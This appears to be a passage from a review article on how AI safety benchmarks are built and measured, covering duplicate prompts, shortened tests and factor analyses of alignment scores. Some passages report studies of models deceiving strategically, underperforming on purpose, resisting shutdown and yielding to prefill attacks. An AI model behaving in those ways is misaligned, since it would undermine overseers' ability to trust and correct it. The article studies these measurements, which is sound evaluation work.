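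Retest reliability can also mislead, because a rater's bias can be as stable as the trait. In a study that McCrae and Mõttus describe, people's self-ratings on three broad traits correlated at about 0.80 with their self-ratings six years later, but at only about 0.55 with their spouses' ratings of them. McCrae and Mõttus estimate that such bias accounts for 39% of the variance in a typical facet scale, nearly as much as the 42% that reflects the person's real characteristics. Adding items does not remove the bias, so they propose combining raters. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to combine several automated judges.

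### The case for homogeneous scales

Defenders of homogeneous scales can reply that weakly correlated items may have nothing in common. The total then has no clear meaning, and two test-takers can reach the same total in different ways. For example, two models might each refuse 80% of harmful requests, but one fails occasionally on every topic while the other fails on every request about self-harm. Separate scores for fraud, self-harm and privacy would show the difference. Homogeneous scales also make findings easier to explain. If a mixed scale predicts an outcome, a researcher cannot tell which of its components is responsible.

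Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Alternative metaphors for validity*, take the opposite side and argue for broad sets of items chosen because they predict something. Their own results support part of each position. Using data from more than 200,000 volunteers, they predicted three outcomes from five broad trait scales, from 27 narrower scales, and from individual items picked for their predictive power. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual outcomes:

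| Predictors | Views on gun control | Interest in science | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 broad scales | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 27 narrower scales | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Best 5 items | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Best 20 items | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The individual items were clearly the best predictors only for gun control. The best of these items was about whether people tended to vote for liberal candidates, which predicts accurately but explains very little about personality. The 27 narrower scales were the best predictors of interest in science and tied for best on environmental behaviour. Paunonen (1998), in *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior*, likewise found that narrow traits could improve on predictions from broad factors.

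Narrow, consistent scales are not a problem if a researcher uses many of them to cover different things and keeps their scores separate. They become a problem when a researcher uses just one to represent the whole construct. A safety suite could likewise use similar prompts within each content area and score each area separately.

### Whether safety causes the answers or consists of them

Part of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of construct, which Neuendorf distinguishes following Bollen and Lennox (1991). A reflective construct causes people's answers. Self-esteem, for example, influences how people respond to every question about their worth, so good items should correlate. A formative construct is made up of its indicators. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines education, income, occupational prestige and neighbourhood wealth. A pay rise increases a person's status without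 giving them a degree, so income belongs in the measure even if it correlates weakly with education.

The Apgar score for newborn babies is a medical example. A doctor or midwife gives zero, one or two points for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. The five signs may well correlate, since a lack of oxygen affects them all, but the score does not depend on their correlation. Each sign is included because it matters to the baby's condition. Replacing breathing with a second measure of heart rate might raise alpha but would make the score worse.

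Some parts of safety look reflective. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training gives a model a general readiness to refuse harmful requests. If so, that readiness causes its answers to many prompts, and prompts that do not correlate with the rest are suspect. Safety as a whole looks more like the Apgar score. People call a model safe when it refuses to help criminals, tells the truth, protects private information and answers harmless questions sensibly, and a model can do one of these well and another badly. On this view, a low correlation between honesty and refusal shows how models behave and is not a fault in the suite, but leaving out privacy changes what the total means.

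Someone could still argue that a single property, such as how well a model has absorbed its developer's intentions, causes good behaviour in every area. This reflective theory of safety predicts substantial correlations between areas. It would also satisfy a strict definition of validity from Borsboom and colleagues, discussed by Sijtsma, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A composite cannot meet that definition because it does not cause its own parts.

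Anyone who treats safety as a composite has to justify which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. Correlations cannot settle either choice. Sijtsma describes a proposal from marketing research to have experts decide what a measure should contain, but objects that agreement among experts cannot replace empirical study.

The choice also affects how researchers should analyse scores. McCrae and Mõttus point out that adding up items implicitly defines a trait as everything its items contain, while factor analysis and item response theory usually define it as only what the items share. A safety suite that reports an average uses the first definition. A researcher who then extracts a common factor from the same suite switches to the second, and the factor may barely reflect a content area that contributes heavily to the average.

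### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Tests of people have to be short, a limit that hardly applies to models. People get bored or annoyed by repetitive questionnaires, so the designer has to choose between breadth and precision. A model can answer thousands of prompts, so a benchmark can include forty prompts on each of forty harms. The main constraints are writing varied prompts and judging the answers.

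The advice to prefer retest reliability is also harder to apply to language models. A person who answers the same question two weeks later has had time to forget the first answer and to change mood. A model set to choose its most probable words will give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not the question is good. Rewording the prompt might be a closer equivalent, although it would also test how sensitive the model is to wording.

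The largest difference between psychological tests and safety benchmarks is in who or what is tested. McCrae and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of people, most of whom had separate upbringings, whereas safety researchers have far fewer models, many of them related. Two benchmark items may therefore correlate only because one developer's models share a tendency. Psychologists face a similar problem with twins, but they know which people are related and use this to estimate heritability. Evaluators often have to guess how models are related, because developers rarely publish all their training data.

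## Item-level studies: duplicate prompts and shortened benchmarks

An evaluator can look for repetition inside a safety benchmark by comparing the wording of its prompts or how models respond to them. Comparing wording is easier because it doesn't require running any models. Responses are better evidence, because two prompts are redundant only if the models that pass one also tend to pass the other. Researchers have found plenty of repetition with both methods, and some have used models' responses to cut benchmarks down to a few dozen items.

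### Near-duplicates and the effective number of items

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models for their potential to help someone misuse chemistry and biology. Their evaluation includes 200 open-ended queries that measure how much usable detail a model gives when it complies. To check for repetition, they broke each query into overlapping strings of eight characters and calculated the share of strings each pair of queries had in common. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162 distinct ones. All 38 came from one collection of questions about laboratory protocols, where the largest group contained twelve near-copies.

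Repeated queries don't shift the average score if they are no easier or harder than the rest, but they make it look more precise than it is. Jin and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval that assumes 200 independent queries would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) is called for short, traces the standard correction to Kish (1965). If n prompts come in clusters of m, then

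effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r measures how much more alike one model's results are within a cluster than between clusters. (The r in the formula for alpha instead describes how items correlate across models.) Every prompt counts in full when r is 0, and each cluster counts as one prompt when r is 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to benchmarks whose builders generate many prompts from a few templates. With clusters of 25 prompts, an r of 0.1 reduces the effective number of prompts to 29% of the nominal number.

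If each of SORRY-Bench's 44 kinds of harm counts as a cluster of ten prompts, its effective size is:

| Correlation within clusters (r) | Effective number of items | Factor by which the interval widens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 232 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 119 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 44 | 3.2 |

This calculation treats the 44 kinds of harm as a sample from a larger population of harms. An evaluator who cares only about those 44 faces less uncertainty.

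The difference matters most when a model gets a perfect score. If a model refuses all 440 requests and the prompts are independent, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than 0.7% of similar requests. If only the 44 clusters count, the limit is 6.6%. These limits are approximate, since the formula corrects variances and was not designed for counts of rare failures. A perfect score also makes it impossible to estimate r, because all the results are the same. When results do vary, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests using clustered standard errors, which use the correlation found in the data instead of an assumed value.

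The groups in FUSE differ in size, so a plain average gives a group of twelve near-copies twelve times the weight of a single query. If a model's results were identical within every group, the effective number of queries would be 200² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes, or about 82. An interval that treats all 200 queries as independent would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The figure of 162 applies to an average that counts each group once. Removing the duplicates hardly changed how the twelve models ranked on expected harm (rank correlation 0.99).

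Duplicates also raise alpha. In the invented example from the start, ten prompts on different harms had an average correlation of 0.2 and an alpha of 0.71. If the evaluator adds an exact copy of each prompt and every model gives the same answer to both copies, the average correlation rises to 0.24 and alpha to 0.86. Every model's total doubles, so the test ranks the models as before and is no more valid.

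### Repetition in widely used datasets

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that only about 11% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, 16% of the prompts were duplicates, versus 3.5% in its comparison set.

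Counts like these depend on the threshold and the method of comparison. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark automatically from a pool of two million harmful prompts. Their software usually chose a threshold of 0.9, which left redundant prompts in the data, so they lowered it to 0.75. They also compared prompts across datasets and found that around 30% were redundant in three safety benchmarks and 40% in a fourth, AIR-Bench. One reason is that benchmark builders reuse one another's prompts. SaladBench, for example, includes prompts from two earlier datasets.

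Some people who work with these datasets have noticed the repetition. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. One said that BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers, lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same action. Another complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. These are two people's opinions, though the second is consistent with the duplicate counts. The interviews also suggest why repetitive datasets stay in use. One practitioner chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable.

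Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, looked for broader similarities in topic across five safety datasets. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, reduced each list to two dimensions, and grouped nearby prompts. The prompts formed six clusters, on topics such as privacy, self-harm, illegal weapons and criminal planning. The datasets differed in emphasis, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

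The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score compares a prompt's distance from others in its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. At 0.47, a typical prompt is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. Bennion and colleagues chose settings that made this score high, so the real boundaries between topics may be less clear. Style may also have influenced the clusters, since the median prompt had between 55 and 136 characters in three datasets and more than 700 in the other two.

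None of these comparisons can show whether models treat similar prompts alike. "How do I kill a mosquito?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" have nearly the same wording, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Requests for a scam email and a threatening letter may share few words but still be redundant as test items if a model's general readiness to refuse determines its response to both.

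FUSE contains an example of the second case. Besides its 200 queries, it has 298 scenarios in which an automated attacker pressures the model over several turns. No scenario had a text similarity of 0.50 or more with any query. Yet across the twelve models, the defence score from the scenarios had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of queries on which a model did not comply. Part of this agreement arises because both measures count an empty reply as safe.

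### Tests of ten or twenty-five items

Researchers who measure redundancy from responses usually try to shorten a benchmark without changing its results. They began with tests of general ability. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks and metabench cut sets of these tests to 1% to 3% of their items. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) continues this work with subsets of 5% to 15%. These projects measured knowledge and reasoning, so their results may not carry over to safety.

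Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the approach to their 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 items. They fitted an item response model to three quarters of the models, used it to choose items, and tried the shortened tests on the remaining quarter. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. To choose items, they calculated how much information each one gives about a model at a certain level:

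information = a² P(1 − P)

Here, a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives 1 unit of information when the model has a 50% chance of passing, but only 0.19 when the chance is 95%. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 gives at most about 0.06. Information is therefore highest for highly discriminating items that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail.

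From these values, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the three dimensions they had found in the scores. For comparison, they drew random sets of 25 items with the same number from each benchmark. The table gives the typical error in recovering the full score, and the rank correlation with the full results:

| Dimension | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Ranking, chosen items | Ranking, random items |
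|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

They also tried adaptive tests, which give a model a harder item after a pass and an easier one after a failure. Rankings from about ten adaptive items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard (a set of harmless questions that look dangerous). Score errors were 18% to 34% smaller than with ten random items. This advantage soon disappeared in longer tests. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

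Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar study on six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each. They looked for the smallest adaptive test whose ranking correlated at 0.90 or more with the full ranking:

| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items | Ranking, adaptive | Ranking, same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
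| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The two studies differ on whether selecting items carefully helps on HarmBench, but in both, fewer than twenty of its items are enough to rank most models.

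### Why random subsets work so well

A few dozen random items from AIR-Bench can reproduce the model ranking from thousands. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial redundancy, since such a small sample could not reproduce the ranking if most items added something new about which models are safer.

But this can happen even when the items are not near-copies. The score on k random items correlates with the score on a much longer benchmark at about the square root of the k items' alpha. On AIR-Bench, rankings from random subsets of 6 and 38 items correlated with the full ranking at 0.73 and 0.93. Squaring these figures gives alphas of about 0.53 and 0.86, which both correspond to an average correlation between items of roughly 0.15. That is at the bottom of Clark and Watson's range for a broad trait, though allowing for pass/fail scoring would raise the estimate.

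A benchmark can therefore be easy to shorten without being a bloated specific. Even weakly related items have something in common, and a ranking of models depends mostly on what they share. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is enough to estimate national support for a party even though the respondents are not copies of one another, but it provides little information about the views of a small town where no one was polled.

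### Ranking models and finding failures

A shortened benchmark can rank models well and still miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model handles SORRY-Bench perfectly except that it complies with all ten requests about one kind of harm. Its score falls by only 2.3 percentage points, which may not change its rank. A random subset of 25 prompts would have about a 55% chance of missing that kind of harm, and any choice of 25 prompts leaves out at least 19 of the 44 kinds. AIR-Bench divides its prompts into 314 risk categories, and a six-item test that ranks models well can cover at most six of them.

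Models with the same scores can also fail on different prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a typical pair got different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise. When the researchers retested the same model, its results typically changed on 2.8% of items on one benchmark and on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where the automated judge is sensitive to small changes in wording. Noise at the 2.8% rate would explain few of the differences, so two models that look equivalent in a ranking can still pose different risks.

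The two purposes conflict most over items on which every model gets the same result. Such an item has no variance, so it cannot correlate with anything or help to rank models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items that had no variance or had gone unanswered. This makes sense for their analysis, but a removed item may be the only one on a particular hazard. Even if all 192 models refuse to explain how to sabotage a water supply, the prompt is still useful for checking whether the next model will refuse.

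Items that every model fails also have no variance, so a procedure that selects items only by differences between models discards them, even though they may point to a hazard that no developer has dealt with.

Spagliardi and colleagues drop any item with a variance of 0.01 or less. In a pool of their size, this removes only items on which every model had the same result. In a pool of 100 models, it would also remove any item that exactly one model failed, which an evaluator looking for failures would want to see.

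SafetyFlow deliberately includes this kind of removal in building the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues try each prompt on a random set of models and delete it if none gives a harmful response. They consider such prompts, for example "How to make a bomb?", too easy to threaten a model's safety. The filter makes the benchmark harder and spreads out the scores, but it also removes the simple requests that would reveal the most basic failures if a developer accidentally weakened a new model's refusals during later training.

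### How selection for discrimination narrows a test

Even items with plenty of variance can disappear if builders repeatedly keep the ones that agree best with the total score. Imagine a benchmark with 60 prompts on fraud, 30 on privacy and 10 on self-harm. Any two prompts correlate at 0.3 if they are on the same topic and at 0.1 if they are not, so each prompt is equally good at measuring its own topic. Fraud prompts correlate at 0.51 with the total, privacy prompts at 0.37 and self-harm prompts at 0.28, simply because fraud makes up most of the total. Suppose the builder removes the ten weakest items by this standard, and then the thirty weakest of those that remain:

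| Stage | Fraud | Privacy | Self-harm | Average correlation | Alpha | Correlation with the original self-harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.959 | 0.47 |
| First cut | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.960 | 0.35 |
| Second cut | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.963 | 0.29 |

Alpha rises slightly at each stage, although the test gets shorter and loses two of its three topics. In real data, prompts on the same topic differ in quality, so the test would narrow less abruptly, but it would still narrow whenever the largest topic dominates the total score. Selecting items with a one-dimensional item response model tends to favour the same items.

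The results on SafetyBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories, may be an example. Random subsets of about 556 items reached a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 when Spagliardi and colleagues stopped it at around 3,000 items. A fixed test that they forced to include items of all difficulties reached 0.91. The adaptive test may have concentrated on one dimension while the full score reflected several. Noise is another likely cause, because the researchers estimated the discrimination of more than 11,000 items from only 19 models.

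With so few models, an item can look discriminating by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models in half and using the first half to choose the 25 most discriminating items. On the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that item statistics depend on which models are tested. An evaluator who selects items using current models may therefore discard items that would distinguish between later ones.

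Quotas can limit the loss of content. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread 25 items over all eight benchmarks instead of using a separate test for each dimension, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Separate short tests kept more of the information about truthfulness but required more items in total. A quota for each kind of harm would similarly ensure that every kind keeps at least one prompt, even if that prompt discriminates poorly between models.

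Evaluators can also check how well a shortened test reproduces the score in each content area. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a study of general ability tests, points out that errors in different areas can cancel out. A short safety test might overstate a model's resistance to fraud by ten points and understate its protection of privacy by ten, and still match the overall score. The study recommends reporting the average error for each area alongside the overall error.

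Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that a short test can reproduce the results of the full benchmark, but that this does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use or that the same items will stay informative for future models. If the full benchmark omits privacy, even a perfect 25-item version will omit it too. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the resources saved to run a wider range of benchmarks, which could cover content that the original test leaves out.

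## Factor analyses of safety and alignment scores

Running a wider range of benchmarks adds little if models that behave safely in one way nearly always behave safely in others. Three groups tested this in 2026 with factor analysis or principal component analysis, and their results were very different. One found a single dimension behind 37 behaviours. Another needed two or three dimensions for eight benchmarks, and a group at OpenAI found that 33 evaluations were only weakly related.

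### One component behind 37 behaviours

The main argument for a single dimension comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a study of alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure. In one scenario, a user asks for help pitching a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past successes when the model objects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 graded each response from 1 to 5 against criteria specific to the scenario. Petrova and Burden then compared the models' scores on 37 behaviours, such as resisting flattery, protecting privacy and accepting shutdown.

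Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Of the 666 correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.540. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, and alpha was 0.978. Petrova and Burden conclude that there is a general alignment factor, similar to the general intelligence factor that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests. They suggest that future evaluations could use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest, and that a model's general score might predict how it handles untested situations.

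They argue that several results converge on this conclusion: the positive correlations, the high alpha, the large first component and a parallel analysis that kept one component. But most of these are the same result in different forms. Alpha follows from the number of behaviours and their average correlation:

alpha = 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 19.98 / 20.44 = 0.98

With 37 behaviours, an average correlation of 0.2 would still give an alpha of 0.90. The denominator in the alpha calculation, 20.44, is also the smallest first eigenvalue that 37 scores with the observed average correlation can have. The first component therefore had to capture at least 20.44/37, or 55%, of the variance. The small size of the second component is more informative, because it would have been larger if the behaviours had split into two big groups.

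Parallel analysis could easily have missed smaller groups of behaviours. With 37 behaviours and only 24 models, random data can produce a first eigenvalue as high as 5.34. The threshold for a second component is lower, probably a little above 4. The study's robustness category, which concerns attempts to get around a model's safeguards, contains three behaviours, so a separate factor for them could have an eigenvalue of 3 at most. Parallel analysis would have missed that factor even if it were real.

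The loadings also show that the general score is a poor proxy for some behaviours. The square of a loading is the share of that behaviour's variance that the component explains:

| Behaviour | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
| Protecting private data | 0.809 | 65% |
| Resisting prefill attacks | 0.493 | 24% |
| Accepting valid corrections | 0.468 | 22% |
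| Following the right instructions when they conflict | 0.428 | 18% |
| Not underperforming on purpose | 0.232 | 5% |
| Accepting shutdown or modification | −0.113 | 1% |

The component explains less than a quarter of the variance in seven of the 37 behaviours. In some cases, this is because nearly every model did well. For example, the average score for not underperforming on purpose was 4.83 out of 5. This doesn't explain the result for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets it continue, because scores there ranged from 1.80 to 4.76. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall average, 4.66, but scored 3.36 on prefill attacks, so a buyer who relied on the general score would miss this weakness.

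Petrova and Burden single out the negative loading for shutdown, which they label self-preservation, and write in one passage that models high on the general factor show less of it. But their rubric gives 5 points to a model that supports keeping a kill switch and 1 point to a model that argues against it, so a negative loading would mean that models higher on the factor did slightly worse on shutdown. Their discussion fits this reading, since it suggests that self-preservation may need separate training. With only 24 models, a loading of −0.113 is compatible with a true value from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the safest conclusion is that, despite the alpha of 0.978, attitudes to shutdown had little to do with the other scores.

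### Other explanations for a general factor

Scores on all 37 behaviours could correlate partly because one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned them. If it gave a particular model's answers slightly higher marks in every scenario because of their style, that model would look better on every behaviour. Psychologists call this shared-method variance.

Petrova and Burden checked the Claude judge against human raters and two other models. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the human raters on 50 transcripts, but the judge and the raters agreed little about which faults were present (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). On about 450 transcripts, its scores correlated at 0.77 with those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and at 0.72 with those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All three judges rated Claude models higher than the others by similar margins, which is good evidence that Claude did not favour its own family,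 but weaker evidence against a preference that all three judges share. If the human sample covered all 24 models, it contained only about two transcripts per model, too few to show whether the judge's errors about a model go in the same direction across behaviours. Rescoring the transcripts with a different judge for each behaviour would test this more directly.

The scenarios also have a common origin. Petrova and Burden generated some with Bloom, a tool that writes tests from a description of a behaviour, found others with an automated auditing tool, and wrote the rest by hand. People reviewed all the machine-written ones. Several of the 37 behaviours also sound much alike, with separate entries for "privacy" and "privacy protection", for "autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy", and for "deception", "strategic deception" and "deception resistance". These resemble Cattell's bloated specifics,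 except that they are whole behaviours rather than single questions. But similar definitions can't explain the 0.928 correlation between keeping stable goals under pressure and avoiding coercive persuasion.

Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may apply similar training to many objectives at once. A company with a large safety team can work on flattery, privacy and sabotage in the same year, while a smaller company does less of each. The scores would then correlate even if training a model to resist flattery had no effect on how it handled private data.

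Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same ambiguity in tests of ability. One underlying ability might determine how well a model does at everything (a "deep" world), or developers might work separately on each ability because customers want all of them (a "contingent" world). Benchmark scores would look nearly the same either way. The article leans slightly towards the contingent view because a small second component distinguished Anthropic's models, which were good at tasks involving tools but weaker at advanced mathematics and vision.

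Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether a general component has a single cause. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that several theories predict a general component without one. For example, tests may draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, or different abilities may help one another develop. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these theories, but an experiment could, by training a model on one behaviour and checking whether the others improve.

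### Two or three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more models but far fewer scores. They separately estimated each model's level on each of eight safety benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the results for the 134 models with complete data.

The single factor that explained 47% of the variance fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Adding a second factor raised the share of variance explained to 69%, and a third raised it to 77%. The CFI, another fit index, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, against a usual minimum of 0.95. No solution brought the RMSEA below 0.06. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a statistical model directly to 5,055 items and tested its predictions on AI models they had held out. Adding a second dimension improved the predictions greatly, a third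 helped about half as much, and a fourth helped much less.

The correlations behind their three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) vary widely:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 |
| OR-Bench-Hard and each of those two | −0.67 to −0.77 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC (health questions) | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (requests to refuse) | 0.52 |
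| TruthfulQA and AHB (harmful requests) | −0.56 |
| Average over all pairs of the eight | 0.10 |

Refusals raise a model's score on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower it on OR-Bench-Hard, whose questions are harmless. In the one-dimensional item-level model, the loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The first dimension is therefore readiness to refuse, whether or not refusal is right. Its correlation with the truthfulness factor was 0.01.

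These three benchmarks show how easily a suite can become more consistent but less valid. Their average correlation is −0.18. If an evaluator reverses the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the average rises to 0.78 and the alpha of the three scores rises to 0.91, even though the prompts and responses are the same. The total now gives models credit for refusing harmless questions, so it is an excellent measure of strictness but a worse measure of safety than the original total.

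The names of the other two factors are less secure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list how each benchmark turns responses into scores, and the methods line up closely with the factors:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
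| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not link the factors to methods; that link is an inference from the list. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, so their content suggests grouping them with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Instead, AdvBench is grouped with the only other benchmark that uses string matching, which typically looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both.

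If eight benchmarks were randomly sorted into one group of four and two pairs, the chance of matching this table would be 1 in 210. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because patterns are easy to find after the fact and the two benchmarks under truthfulness use different tools. Still, differences in scoring may partly explain why the factors separate. Scoring all the responses with the same judge would show how much.

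### Weak correlations among separately built evaluations

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 33 evaluations across 13 OpenAI models, ranging from o3 to GPT-5.5. The evaluations differ in format and grading, and some come from academic groups and some from OpenAI, where the researchers work. They cover deception, flattery, health advice, harmful requests and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

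The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, and the first component captured 28.2% of the variance. To find out what chance alone would produce, Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the average correlation was between −0.019 and 0.029, and the first component captured between 15.3% and 20.8% of the variance. Both observed values are above these ranges but still low, so the evaluations have only a little in common.

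Alpha would hide how little it is:

alpha = 33 × 0.107 / (1 + 32 × 0.107) = 3.53 / 4.42 = 0.80

Many test developers would accept an alpha of 0.80, and with 50 such evaluations it would be 0.86. The table compares the three studies, using the alpha formula for the two that did not report a figure:

| Study | Models | Scores | Average correlation | Alpha | Share of first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
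| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 60% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 47% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 | 33 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 28% |

The bottom two rows have almost the same average correlation, and their alphas differ only because they include different numbers of scores. The 47% in the middle row is high despite the low average correlation because a factor can have both positive and negative loadings, which cancel out in an average.

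Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether a general score can predict results on an evaluation that did not contribute to it. They left out each evaluation in turn, calculated the first component from the other 32, and compared it with the models' results on the one left out. The average rank correlation was 0.288, which is well above chance but explains only about 8% of the variance in ranks. This directly tests whether a few behaviours could stand in for the rest, and the result is discouraging, at least for models as similar as these.

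The factor that explains the most variance differs between studies. In the OpenAI data, it relates most closely to tests of deception, factual accuracy and flattery. Petrova and Burden's highest loadings also involve deception and manipulation. But the largest factor in the eight-benchmark study concerns refusal and is unrelated to truthfulness, so the label "general alignment" would cover at least two different things if applied to all three factors.

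### Models from the same developer

Factor analysis usually assumes that test-takers are independent, but models from the same developer are not. *PhyloLM* (2024) measures how closely models are related, and this measure alone predicted an average of 48% of the variance in benchmark scores.

In Petrova and Burden's results, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in overall scores, compared with about 35% for random groups of the same sizes. Applying the earlier correction for clustered prompts to clustered models reduces the 24 models to the equivalent of about nine independent ones, which is also the number of developers. The correction is designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide to correlations, but the loss of precision would be large. A single correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.77 with 24 independent models, and −0.19 to 0.89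 with nine.

Differences between developers can look like a general factor. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, ranked five developers on 14 scales of undesirable behaviour, such as overconfidence, false balance and several kinds of flattery. Anthropic had the best or second-best average on 13 of them, and Meta had the worst on ten. The agreement between the 14 rankings is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.49, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54.

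The sample includes only five developers, though, and some of the scales overlap. One small model lowered Meta's average, and without it Meta would have ranked third instead of last on two scales. Scores varied about as much between models from the same developer as between developers, so knowing who developed a model is far from enough to predict how it behaves.

When a sample includes few developers, removing one can change the result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18 models' scores on three safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and two knowledge tests. The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance. One safety benchmark, AgentHarm, loaded in the opposite direction from the other four scores, at 0.33. Removing Meta's three models changed that loading to −0.10.

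The first component explains nearly half the variance, but in random data with 18 models and five scores it would typically explain 34% and could explain as much as 44%. When Wang and colleagues used ranks instead of raw scores, the first component's share fell to 40.8%, and parallel analysis kept no components.

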